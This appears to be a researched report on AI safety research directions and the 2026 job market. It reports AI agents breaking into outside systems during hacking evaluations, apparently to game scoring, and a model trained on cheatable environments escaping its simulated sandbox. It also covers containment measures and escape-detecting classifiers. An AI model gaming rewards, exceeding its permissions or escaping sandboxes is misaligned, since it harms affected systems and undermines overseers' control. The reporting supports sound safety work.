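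The reply with the most new evidence is that current models now show some of the faults that theorists predicted, so researchers no longer have to imagine them, as they did in 2016. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. That October, UK AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on.

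Christiano thinks nothing conceptually new has to happen between a model that hacks Hugging Face for reward and one that tries to take over the US government. If he is right, today's models are a reasonable place to study the underlying fault. He accepts this, but he also concludes that waiting for stronger models to fail will not teach researchers much about how to fix them, so they should start looking for a new method now. He thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, and a little into fundamentally new methods.

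Another defence of partial remedies is that they only need to work until AI systems can safely help with the rest of the research. A commenter on *PSA* distinguished methods meant to work at any level of capability from methods meant for the earliest superintelligent systems. The second kind might be much easier to find, and might be enough if those systems had time to work out how to align their successors. A reply in the same discussion calls this "building the plane as we fly it". It concedes a real chance that these methods will break down, but says it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental progress does not help.

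People who do experimental work do not all share this hope. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) rejects the idea that current alignment is good enough for AI to take over the research, and calls for many more rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring and following instructions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 461* (2026) that today's failures are more or less manageable because companies have learned to spot them and work on them, but that better techniques are definitely needed before AI systems start building their own successors. Resolution's founders warn that an AI assistant can make mistakes that are very hard to catch even if it is not scheming, and cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026).

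If existing methods break down, Christiano expects people to have months or perhaps years to find another, with emergencies taking up most of their attention during that time. That is a good reason for some people to work on alternatives early, even if most of the field is right to carry on as it is.

### Where theorists work now

The arguments for theory have attracted much more money than MIRI had in 2016. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) describes a grant to Resolution, a new nonprofit, that is 80 times MIRI's annual budget that year. Resolution is guaranteed $108 million, and the rest depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving, which had once put MIRI through an elaborate review, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

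Resolution brings together researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory (a mathematical theory of how models learn) to alignment. It plans to have the equivalent of 40–80 full-time staff by mid-2028. It hires engineers and operations staff as well as theorists, and says it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it will not match the shares that frontier AI companies offer. The founders do not currently plan to take on people who still need substantial mentoring. They acknowledge that they may make things harder for this group by recruiting from the small pool of experienced researchers that other new organisations also need.

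ARC offers a clearer way in through its visiting researcher posts, which are open all year and typically last ten weeks. Most of its staff began that way. People who apply directly for a permanent post face a much higher bar. Most successful candidates have a strong background in mathematics, physics, computer science or a similar theoretical subject. Experience of machine learning experiments helps but is not required. Newcomers can also apply through MATS. According to its listing, *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, fellows get a place in ARC's Berkeley offices and at least an hour a week with a mentor.

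*My Trip* is a physicist's account of a visit to ARC that came about through a workshop conversation with Mike Winer, an ARC affiliate and postdoctoral physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. ARC seemed to run much like a university computer science lab, with regular meetings, papers and talks, though the visitor had expected something unusually abstract. The staff supplied small projects suited to someone trained in statistical physics. A typical day involved arguing at a whiteboard about how to solve a combinatorics problem.

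These backgrounds are close to what Wentworth recommends. He blames the drift towards easy problems largely on recruitment from university effective altruism clubs, whose members are mostly fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. In his experience, making progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, with or without the degree (he has only a bachelor's). He has tried training people and found no substitute for years of technical study. His estimate rests on his own impressions, but even if it is too high, someone without advanced mathematics would struggle to get a job at ARC.

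Academics can stay where they are and apply for grants, though this is less dependable. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund launched in 2025, with support from companies, charities and other governments, that awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, covered subjects from computer science to cognitive science, and could include computing power and advice from the institute's researchers. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) reports that the first grants went to projects in eight countries and that a second round would follow. By August the fund had closed to applications, and its website said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

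There are few other employers. Nguyen and Barnett list parts of Google DeepMind, which does some work on agent foundations and debate, and scattered academics and independent researchers. Winer says ARC can give some of its problems to academics who know the relevant mathematics, so a physicist or computer scientist may be able to contribute without changing jobs.

### How theorists judge their progress

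ARC's approach starts from the fact that testing can't rule out very rare failures. If a model does nothing dangerous in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its true rate of dangerous behavior is below about 3/*n*. Three million clean trials would support a rate below one in a million, but a model that answers a billion questions a day could still fail a thousand times a day at that rate. *My Trip* suggests that a superintelligence used by billions of people might need a rate nearer one in 10³⁰, which nobody could confirm by testing.

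An engineer who understood the model might do better. If a catastrophe requires three independent faults to occur together, each with a probability below one in 10¹⁰, its probability is below one in 10³⁰. This calculation holds only if the faults are independent, which is a lot to assume about a model that may be trying to deceive people. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, therefore wants to break a model into pieces that are individually harmless and cannot work together to cause harm.

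ARC calls its current guiding idea the matching sampling principle. According to this principle, for any neural network design and any level of precision, some method can estimate a network's behaviour from its internal workings at least as well as running it on sample inputs would, on average over random networks of that design. The method must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

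Winer explains this rule with an example about prime factors. Suppose someone wants to know what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. They check 1,000 at random and find that 520 do. An ordinary sampler would estimate 52%. ARC's kind of estimator starts from a mathematical reason to expect half, and doesn't use the results for some numbers to predict the others. The extra 20 therefore raise its estimate above 50% by only about 20 in a billion. If that estimate turned out to be wrong, ARC would look for a structural reason and add it to the estimator.

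This lets theorists test their estimator without a dangerous model, by checking whether it is more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computing. ARC has already beaten sampling on multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, for inputs drawn from a bell curve. But that result is an average over networks with random settings, whereas training gives real models a great deal of structure. Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial problem about finding such structure, and says that continued failure on simple examples "will be a huge red flag".

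Christiano also estimates his odds, giving ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks its work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6–12 months. That is much faster feedback than MIRI's theorists had, though Christiano and his colleagues will themselves judge whether they have failed.

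UK AISI's alignment team has tried to make theoretical work easier for outsiders to judge. It sketches a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), looks for gaps, and turns each one into a well-defined problem for an existing field such as theoretical computer science. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau (2025) explained that the team checks solutions with both proofs and experiments. Pfau has since helped to found Resolution, which also wants to use both. It hopes to prove that certain training methods would reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough training and data. The proofs will need assumptions that real neural networks may not satisfy, so those assumptions will still have to be tested even if a proof is correct.

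Mathematicians can also drift towards questions they can answer. The critique *ARC's research agenda* (2026) calls the mathematics solid but its relevance to safety unclear. Winer acknowledges two of the gaps. Nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection, a proposed way to notice when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons, into a precise mathematical conjecture, and it has mostly been set aside. He thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what a model should be aligned to. Meanwhile, ARC is making progress on estimating averages, which it knows how to do. ARC may have good reasons for this order of work, but Bob could give similar reasons for his.

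### Evidence that could change minds

A successful prediction would probably be the most persuasive result for a sceptic like Wentworth. Researchers could state in advance which remedies will still work in a much more capable model, and under what conditions, and then be right about faults they had not planted. Repeating this across several generations of models would be more convincing, since one success could be luck.

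People who favour experiments on present models should become less confident if very different training methods keep producing models that game their training, which would be evidence for the joint failure Christiano describes. They should also worry if investigators keep finding serious misbehaviour that the usual monitors missed, especially if such misbehaviour becomes more common as models improve.

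ARC's supporters may have to reconsider sooner, since on Christiano's own timetable they could know by the middle of 2027 that the approach does not work. If it succeeded on a trained language model, for example by predicting a dangerous failure before anyone had seen an example, experimenters would find it hard to dismiss as elegant mathematics.

Some people who share MIRI's view are unlikely to accept any record of success with weaker models as sufficient evidence that stronger ones will be safe, because they expect the first serious failure to leave no chance to recover. They would want a theory good enough to trust in advance, and they want governments to stop the development of stronger models until someone has one.

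## How far the number and mix of jobs have changed

Karnofsky, who welcomes the move to practical work, and Wentworth, who regrets it, both believe it has happened. The most detailed figures on its size come from Stephen McAleese, who has twice estimated how many people work on AI safety and posted the results on the field's online forums. He counts in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time workers count as one. In 2022 he estimated about 400 FTEs, with 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. By September 2025 his estimate was about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

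Earlier estimates that McAleese collected put full-time technical staff at about 50 in 2020 and under 100 in 2021. Even 1,100 is a very small number for a problem that many people in the field think could kill everyone. By comparison, the United Kingdom alone had an estimated 690,900 full-time equivalents in green jobs in 2023.

### How McAleese counted

McAleese lists the organisations he can find and estimates how many people at each work on AI safety. For the 2025 list, he searched with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited the organisations' websites. He looked at staff pages, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. His guesses can be far off. In 2022, his central estimate for technical work was 277 people, which he rounded up to 300, with a range of 99 to 558.

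McAleese also fitted growth curves to the 2025 list. The number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and the number of technical staff by 21%. Non-technical work grew by roughly 30% a year, although a straight line fitted those figures well. He had no staff records for past years, so he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. He therefore counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. Someone who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this research, while the curve showed about 50, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Inflated early numbers make later growth look slower, so 21% is probably an underestimate of the growth in technical staff.

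His 2022 model instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from nothing. It predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, but he counted 620, 28% more. Some of that gap is real growth and some comes from a more thorough search. One reader noticed that each new count turned up people who had already been working for years, and suggested that the true figure might be 50–100% higher than the latest count.

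Part of the fivefold rise in non-technical staff also comes from a longer list of organisations. Ten organisations on the 2025 list, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, existed by 2021 but were not named in the 2022 count. They account for 107 FTEs, and many of those jobs presumably existed in 2022.

### How much of the work is theory

McAleese put each technical organisation in a category. Adding up the groups still active in 2025 gives this breakdown:

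| Category | FTEs | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, mostly empirical | 210 | Apart Research, Google DeepMind |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 122 | Anthropic, Goodfire |
| Evaluations | 100 | UK AISI, METR |
| Safety of language models | 82 | OpenAI |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 12 | Dovetail Research, ARC |
| Everything else | 98 | Several university groups, Redwood Research |

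The entries add up to 624, slightly more than McAleese's total of 620. He entered Apart Research twice, and the total is 604 in another version of his list. Theorists make up about 2% of the technical total whichever figure is used, with eight FTEs across three small agent foundations groups and four at ARC. McAleese lists MIRI's technical side as closed in 2024, the year its agent foundations team left.

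The true share of theorists is probably somewhat higher. A third of the technical staff are in the miscellaneous category, and if one in ten of them were theorists, the share would be about 5%. Timaeus, which has eight FTEs, is listed under interpretability, but its mathematical work could reasonably count as theory. UK AISI is listed under evaluations, although its alignment team does some theory. A list of organisations can also easily miss independent researchers. Wentworth, for example, was counted in 2022 among 80 "other" researchers but is not on the 2025 list. Even so, the share would reach 10% only if McAleese had missed or misfiled about 50 theorists.

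It is harder to say how far theorists' share has fallen. The 2025 list gives only current staffing, so it doesn't show how many theorists there were in 2015 or 2020. The 2022 count gives some indication, since MIRI and ARC had 12 researchers between them, about 4% of the technical total. But an unknown number of the 80 "other" researchers were also theorists, and even a few dozen would make the share much higher.

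The 2% may already be out of date, because Resolution launched after the count. If it reaches its planned 40–80 staff, it alone could employ more theorists than all the groups McAleese labelled as theory had in 2025.

### Whom the count leaves out

An academic who works on technical safety objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, while plenty of university researchers work on the same problems without using the label. The critic also suspected that he had missed a lot of work in China, where his list has only a few entries, such as a ten-person group at Peking University. McAleese accepted the main point. A researcher who splits their time between ordinary language-model work and new alignment methods would not appear in his figures.

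The count also covers companies poorly, though many of the new jobs are supposed to be there. McAleese lists 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He included only teams that seemed to work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and estimated their size partly from their publications. This may leave out engineers who build misuse safeguards, because they publish less and may belong to a product team. Security staff are even less likely to appear. McAleese lists 21 security FTEs, none at a frontier AI company, but Dagens PS's *AI-jättarna slåss om oväntad kompetens* cites the workforce analysts Revelio Labs, who found 33 people in counter-espionage roles at Anthropic and 22 at OpenAI in 2026. Some of them may be protecting trade secrets more than public safety, but their job also includes guarding dangerous models against theft.

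Other entries are too high. A member of staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said that its 25 FTEs also covered ethics and the humanities. Perhaps a quarter of them worked on governing very powerful AI. McAleese said he could lower the figure. The academic critic expected the omissions to outweigh such overcounts, which seems likely, at least for technical work.

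Better data would not settle every case, because people disagree about where AI safety ends. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared research on AI safety with research on AI ethics, which has mostly dealt with injustice and harms that people already suffer. They took the ethics papers from two established conferences, but AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Like McAleese, they had to decide who belonged to the field before they could study it. They then used a language model to classify the papers, and about 95% were classified as not seriously engaging with the other field. Including ethics institutes in a count but leaving out university "responsible AI" centres places the boundary somewhere between the two fields, and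 moving it could add or remove many non-technical jobs.

### Growth in AI research as a whole

Even if AI safety gains hundreds of jobs, it could still fall behind research on making AI more capable. A reader of McAleese's figures pointed out that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine learning papers published each year was doubling roughly every two years. The reader estimated that capabilities research was growing by 30–40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety staff.

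This comparison is rough because company headcounts include salespeople and paper counts don't measure jobs. But McAleese's rounded technical totals for 2022 and 2025, which don't depend on his assumption about past staffing, imply growth of only about 26% a year. Technical safety has probably not caught up with the rest of AI research, and it may have fallen further behind.

### LinkedIn's 91%

The press reported a much faster rate in autumn 2026. Daniel Shapero, LinkedIn's chief executive, told the company's Talent Connect conference that AI safety vacancies had risen by 91% in a year. Exame's *IA cria nova frente de trabalho* (2026) carried the figure on 30 September. Segye Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper, dated the announcement to 1 October and described the figure as a rise in hiring demand. Because the figure covers advertised jobs, it does not show how many people were hired.

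None of the coverage makes clear what LinkedIn counted. Exame, Segye Ilbo and two Ukrainian reports, InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) and Glavcom's *Компанії різко збільшили попит на фахівців із безпеки ШІ*, do not list the job titles or countries covered. They also do not give the starting number of vacancies, so a 91% rise could mean 90 extra vacancies or 9,000. All four repeat the same figure from LinkedIn, so together they are no better evidence than one report.

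Journalists had to choose their own examples, and they chose very different jobs. Segye Ilbo described researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who test whether people can supervise models more capable than themselves. InternetUA listed a data scientist on OpenAI's safety team, but also an Anthropic analyst who enforces usage rules (including those on child protection), a Google strategist for child and family safety, and a programme manager in Meta's integrity team. Glavcom mentioned compliance and an overlap with cybersecurity.

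Some of this work prevents severe harm from AI, for example by stopping people from using a model to produce images of child abuse. But technology companies employed people to protect children and moderate content long before they had capable language models. If LinkedIn's category includes such jobs, they could account for most of the increase while vacancies in alignment research or evaluations stayed the same. In 2022, McAleese set out to count people working to reduce existential risk, so his growth rates and LinkedIn's may describe largely different groups of workers.

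The 91% rise suggests that employers are advertising more jobs under the name of AI safety. LinkedIn reported in August 2026 that postings for AI jobs in the United States had roughly doubled since 2023, so safety vacancies appear to have risen nearly as much in one year as AI vacancies did in about three. Some of the rise in safety vacancies could come from employers giving existing jobs a newly fashionable name.

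In *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, a narrower source, the staff who run 80,000 Hours' job board noted fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over a year and more at Google DeepMind. They also hear from employers who want people with decades of experience but may never advertise the post.

### Jobs that did not exist in 2022

The safest way to measure the change is to look only at organisations founded after McAleese's first count in 2022, rather than compare his two totals, because he could not have overlooked these organisations the first time. About 240 of the 620 technical FTEs and about 190 of the 489 non-technical FTEs on his 2025 list are at organisations founded in 2023 or later. Together, that is roughly 430 FTEs, more than he found in the entire field in 2022. The staffing figures are still guesses, and some of these people moved from older organisations.

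They also do the kinds of work that Karnofsky describes. The three groups listed under evaluations, METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI, all date from 2023. Government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States account for about 135 of the new FTEs, counting both technical and policy staff at UK AISI. The number of practical jobs has therefore grown, though the exact amount is uncertain.

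There is less evidence that theorists have left the field. The named theory groups had about 12 people in both 2022 and 2025, though they were not all the same groups. Going by these numbers, theory was already a small part of the field in 2022 and has stayed about the same size while other work has grown. The larger change may have come earlier, between MIRI's years as the biggest group and McAleese's first count, but his figures are least reliable for that period.

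## What the jobs involve and which skills employers ask for

Between March 2023 and March 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 3,654 openings in AI safety and security on its job board and tagged each one with the main skills it required. Research appeared on 43% of the listings, policy on 24.4%, software engineering on 20.7% and information security on 18.7%. Operations appeared on 19.2%, but until mid-2024 that tag also covered strategy, so the true share was probably closer to 15%.

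Many openings had two or three tags. About a quarter of the research openings were also policy openings, so the 43% includes plenty of people who will never train a model. Nearly half of the openings in policy and in software engineering also called for research skills. The mix varies widely between employers:

| Employer | Openings | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| Six AI companies | 645 | Information security 48.7%, software engineering 39.2%, research 37.1% |
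| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 46.6%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 54.9%, research 48.2%, software engineering 23.6% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 85.6%, policy 22.3%, information security 19.7% |

The six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) asked for security skills more often than research skills. They placed fewer than a fifth of the listings on the board but nearly half of the security jobs. Only about 12% of other employers' listings asked for security skills. McAleese's headcount included no security staff at frontier AI companies, so it left out one of the main jobs these companies were trying to fill.

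More than half of the public-sector openings were at UK AISI, which hires far more engineers than other government bodies. The other bodies asked for policy skills in three-quarters of their openings and software engineering in only 12%. The table leaves out another 1,954 openings, many of them at small companies.

Job listings give an imperfect picture of hiring. Employers fill some posts, especially senior ones, without advertising them. 80,000 Hours lists only jobs it thinks could do a lot of good, and its tags leave out secondary skills, so a policy job may require some knowledge of machine learning but not be tagged for it. One listing can lead to several hires, or to none. In October 2026, four of the eight listings on the AI Security Institute's own job page were only invitations to express interest. Such listings are probably rare on the 80,000 Hours board, but the total includes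 them.

The figures also combine three years of listings, so they show the mix of skills but not how it changed. They end in March 2026, before the break-ins by AI agents that summer.

### Research scientists and engineers

Alignment researchers at AI companies spend much of their time running experiments on language models. Anthropic's January 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, lists sample projects that include training a model to get around the company's own safety techniques and seeing how well it does, building tools to measure how effective new jailbreaks are, and writing scripts that produce evaluation questions. Anthropic was still advertising the job at the end of June.

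Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment from that summer that illustrates the work. Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks had helped cause several incidents in which its models broke into outside computer systems. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments (tasks together with their scoring rules) in which models had cheated or could have cheated. They then put the model through simulated incidents, with another language model producing the computer systems' responses so that nothing real was at risk. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack other simulated systems. The same model without this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly.

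The comparison clearly showed what training on such tasks can do, but the team could not use it to determine what caused the real incidents. Anthropic does not believe that cheating in training was the only cause. Colleagues can check whether an experiment like this worked, but they still have to judge how much they can learn from it about the original problem.

Engineers on these teams also do work that resembles quality control. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, so it froze changes to them for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat, and returned them to use only after fixing them. It is easier to tell when this work has succeeded, although reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

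For the research job, Anthropic wants significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, some experience of empirical AI research, and some familiarity with technical safety work. Published papers help but are not essential. Although Anthropic tells candidates that they do not need formal credentials, it requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, so people without a degree presumably need a strong record of work. For a related job, improving the honesty and character of the models it releases, Anthropic asked for a master's degree, a doctorate or equivalent experience.

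The distinction between people who lead research and people who contribute to it is more useful than the one between engineers and scientists, since Anthropic's advertisement puts both words in the same job title. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, leads propose projects, set the direction and manage a team. They need better research taste and theoretical understanding than contributors, and the vast majority of leads have a PhD. Contributors to empirical research need to be very good at programming.

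The 80,000 Hours guide also describes two tests that candidates can try. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview a research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would immediately interview anyone who could, in a few weeks, write a complex new feature for a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. The guide is undated, and several of its figures are from 2020 to 2023, so both tests may be easier to pass now that AI tools write so much code.

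Theoretical research has fewer jobs, particularly for contributors. When ARC was hiring for these jobs in 2023, it was open to people with no research background. It looked for creativity, practice in designing algorithms or proving theorems, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and evidence that the candidate had thought a lot about alignment.

### Evaluators

Evaluators test models and explain the results to people who have to act on them. In METR's 2026 advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, the evaluator first connects a new model to a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. The evaluator then runs the model on METR's tasks, checks the results carefully, draws graphs and writes up the conclusions. The readers may be regulators, the company that built the model, or the public. Several evaluations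 can be under way at once, so the job also involves a good deal of project management.

A broken task can make a model look weaker than it is, and a loophole can make it look stronger. METR therefore wants people who read closely enough to spot bugs in transcripts, the records of what a model did. It also wants strong software engineers who work fast. Although METR is a research organisation, it lists research taste and good writing only as "nice to haves", because much of the work is getting large numbers of tests to run properly.

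METR wants evaluations to have a formal place in regulation, but admits that it does not yet run them with the scale, reliability or speed this would require. It also has to keep replacing its evaluations. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Models have nearly reached the top of its scale, and METR expects to start using a new version within 6 to 18 months.

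Some of the people who keep evaluations running need no background in AI safety. METR (2026) sought an engineer to manage its cloud computing and required at least eight years of professional experience with such systems, while familiarity with AI safety was a bonus. The engineer would look after thousands of programs running at once and help with ordinary IT support, such as setting up accounts for new staff.

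METR judges candidates mainly on sample work, according to its *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. METR's general application form, in use since January 2023, describes one to three work tests, one or two interviews and ideally a trial of one to four weeks. METR pays for any test that should take more than an hour. Someone with an unusual CV may do better in this process than in one that begins by screening for degrees and past employers, but a trial of several weeks is hard to fit around another job.

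The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also recruits evaluators. Its *Alignment Red Team Research Engineer/Scientist* studies misalignment in frontier models and tests for it. Candidates need to be good at programming, especially in Python, and at machine learning. Experience with AI research projects is an advantage.

In 2026 evaluators also had to learn more about containment. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests of their hacking ability. A misconfiguration had left an outside partner's test environment connected to the internet. Five days later, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's own tests, in which staff had deliberately given the model internet access.

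Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain precautions. Before a test, they should have the model look for a way out of the sandbox, under close supervision and with no internet connection. They should also check that the task has a solution, because an agent that cannot complete a task will often look for another way to do it. They should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". If they only tell the model that it has no access, and they are wrong, it may treat real systems it finds as part of the simulation. During the test, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning and actions, and if the model goes out of bounds, alert a person and end the run.

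### Safeguards for released models

Engineers who work on production safeguards build classifiers, programs that check a released model's inputs and outputs and block anything dangerous. In a typical project, an engineer might collect examples of dangerous and innocent requests, train a classifier to tell them apart, and then disguise the dangerous ones in different ways to see which get through.

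Engineers who build safety classifiers have to limit both the harmful requests they miss and the harmless ones they block. A classifier that blocks every question about viruses will stop some would-be bioterrorists, but it will also block legitimate questions from nurses and biology students. The engineers can measure both error rates on their own examples within days, but they know much less about how the classifier will handle attacks they have not thought of.

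The main requirement is skill in machine learning. A recruiting post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, asked for a strong background in applied machine learning or machine learning research and did not require safety experience. The jobs were open at several levels of seniority. In July 2026, Anthropic was hiring 32 specialists to stop people from using its models for nuclear weapons, explosives, cybercrime and fraud, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026). The OECD labels that summary as AI-generated, so the number may be wrong.

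The same skills are useful for controlling the models themselves. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to detect when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets onto the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Engineers then made a second version for training, with changes meant to avoid the danger Christiano described of encouraging the model to evade the classifier.

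### Security staff

Security staff protect the systems on which companies train, test and run their models. They have to stop outsiders from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because a thief could run the model without the company's safeguards. More recently, they have also had to stop the company's own models from getting out of these systems.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* post, which closed to applications in July 2026, is a fairly typical engineering job in this area. The engineer works out how someone might attack a new evaluation system, fixes any weaknesses for every team at once, and builds tools that make the secure way of working the easiest. The engineer also proves that software has not been tampered with before researchers use it, and plans how to respond to an attack.

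UK AISI wanted a strong software engineer who knew Python or a similar language, had experience of cloud systems, and enjoyed working out how things break. It did not require a career in security and expected the person to learn much of the security work on the job. The role also needed government security clearance, for which candidates should normally have lived in the United Kingdom for the previous five years. The institute sponsors candidates without clearance, but the residence condition could rule out an excellent engineer from abroad.

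Smaller organisations need these skills as well. When METR advertised for a security engineer (*Platform Engineer, Application Security*), it explained that its work depends on the trust of AI companies, governments and the public. Companies would probably stop sharing confidential information with an evaluator that leaked it.

Security teams can rarely judge their work by the absence of known break-ins, because nobody may have tried or the team may not have noticed. They can still measure specific improvements, such as a reduction in the number of people and programs with permanent access to a model's weights. Anthropic reduced that number in 2026 and set its computing clusters to block outgoing connections unless staff allow them.

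Those changes were part of a larger effort in which about 150 of Anthropic's product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and researchers rotated out of model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped building most new features. The moves were temporary, and each team had to meet strict criteria before it returned to its old work. Most had done so by early summer.

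CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* mentions the 150 engineers at the end of a story about the break-ins, but Anthropic began the effort in early April, nearly four months before it disclosed the first incidents. Its security team had concluded that Mythos was powerful enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that staff were using so many autonomous agents that the usual ways of controlling access no longer worked. The effort did not prevent the incidents, because Anthropic gave too little attention to evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

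The incidents more directly changed the work of security and evaluation staff, who paused tests, moved the riskiest sandboxes to stronger isolation, extended monitoring and drew up the precautions for partners. Anthropic has not said how many people this took, but it did say that the incidents had made security more urgent than it previously believed.

A second large move of staff followed on 30 November. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was adding more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. According to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the additional staff had been working on reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, the teams that make models more capable. Anthropic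 also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the decision.

By Anthropic's account, neither of the large staff moves was a response to a break-in. They still suggest that the company needed much more security and safety work than its specialists could do. But it met that need by reassigning existing employees, which does not necessarily create a vacancy for anyone else. Product engineers could do the work, which supports UK AISI's view that a good engineer can learn security. Someone already at an AI company may be able to move into security work more easily than an outsider with the same skills.

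### Policy and governance staff

People in policy and governance work on the rules that AI companies follow, whether set by governments or by the companies themselves. They might work in a ministry, think tank, advocacy group or company. A typical project could be responding to a government consultation on testing dangerous models. The analyst would ask engineers what the tests can detect, work out what a law could reasonably require, explain this in a few pages to officials with no technical background, then try to persuade them.

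Policy work requires practical knowledge of how a particular government works, including who makes a decision and when it can still be influenced. People also need to write clearly and get on with officials and politicians who disagree with each other. Employers particularly value those who understand both the technology and the policy. Employers on the 80,000 Hours board seldom wanted lawyers with legal skills alone. Only 44 openings had a legal tag, and of those, 27 also called for policy skills and 25 for research skills.

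The necessary experience may take less time to acquire than outsiders expect. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey of AI safety organisation leaders about their hiring needs. One to three years of general policy experience seemed to be plenty. Legal work counts towards this, as do studying legislation, contributing to public consultations and building relationships. Government internships are useful because people find much of this hard to learn from books.

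Location and nationality restrict the choice of jobs more in policy than in research. Someone who wants to influence American federal policy will probably have to spend a lot of time in Washington, and work on European Union policy is mostly in Brussels. Some government posts are open only to citizens or to people who can get a security clearance, and others require a degree in law or policy.

Policy staff can see whether officials adopted a recommendation. They usually cannot tell whether the officials would have done the same without them, and it may take years to learn whether a rule made anyone safer. So even in a good policy job, with a clear task and a supportive manager, staff can get feedback not much better than theorists had in 2016.

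### Auditors and compliance staff

Compliance staff make sure that a company follows the rules it is subject to and can prove it. Auditors check this from outside. Until recently, AI companies mostly set their own safety rules, so outside auditors had little to do unless a company invited them in. The tags on the 80,000 Hours job board reflect this, as they include law and finance but not auditing or compliance.

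New laws should create more of this work. An Illinois audit requirement takes effect in 2028, so AI companies and potential auditors know when they will need staff. Amodei has called for much broader legislation. As Mathur described it, companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the model, and regulators could block its training or release. Independent evaluators would also work inside the companies with much the same access as employees.

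Such a law would create a need for people to write the assessments, others to check them, and officials able to judge the results. But it is only a proposal, and anyone who trained specifically for these jobs would be relying on legislators to pass it. The Illinois requirement is a firmer reason to expect work, although companies may not recruit for it until the date is close.

Some evaluators already do much of what an auditor would do. In 2026 METR spent three months assessing risk across the industry, gathering information from companies and running its own evaluations. According to its *Careers* page, it has also contributed to standards for conducting evaluations. Auditors will need standards like these because otherwise two competent people could examine the same model and disagree about whether it had passed.

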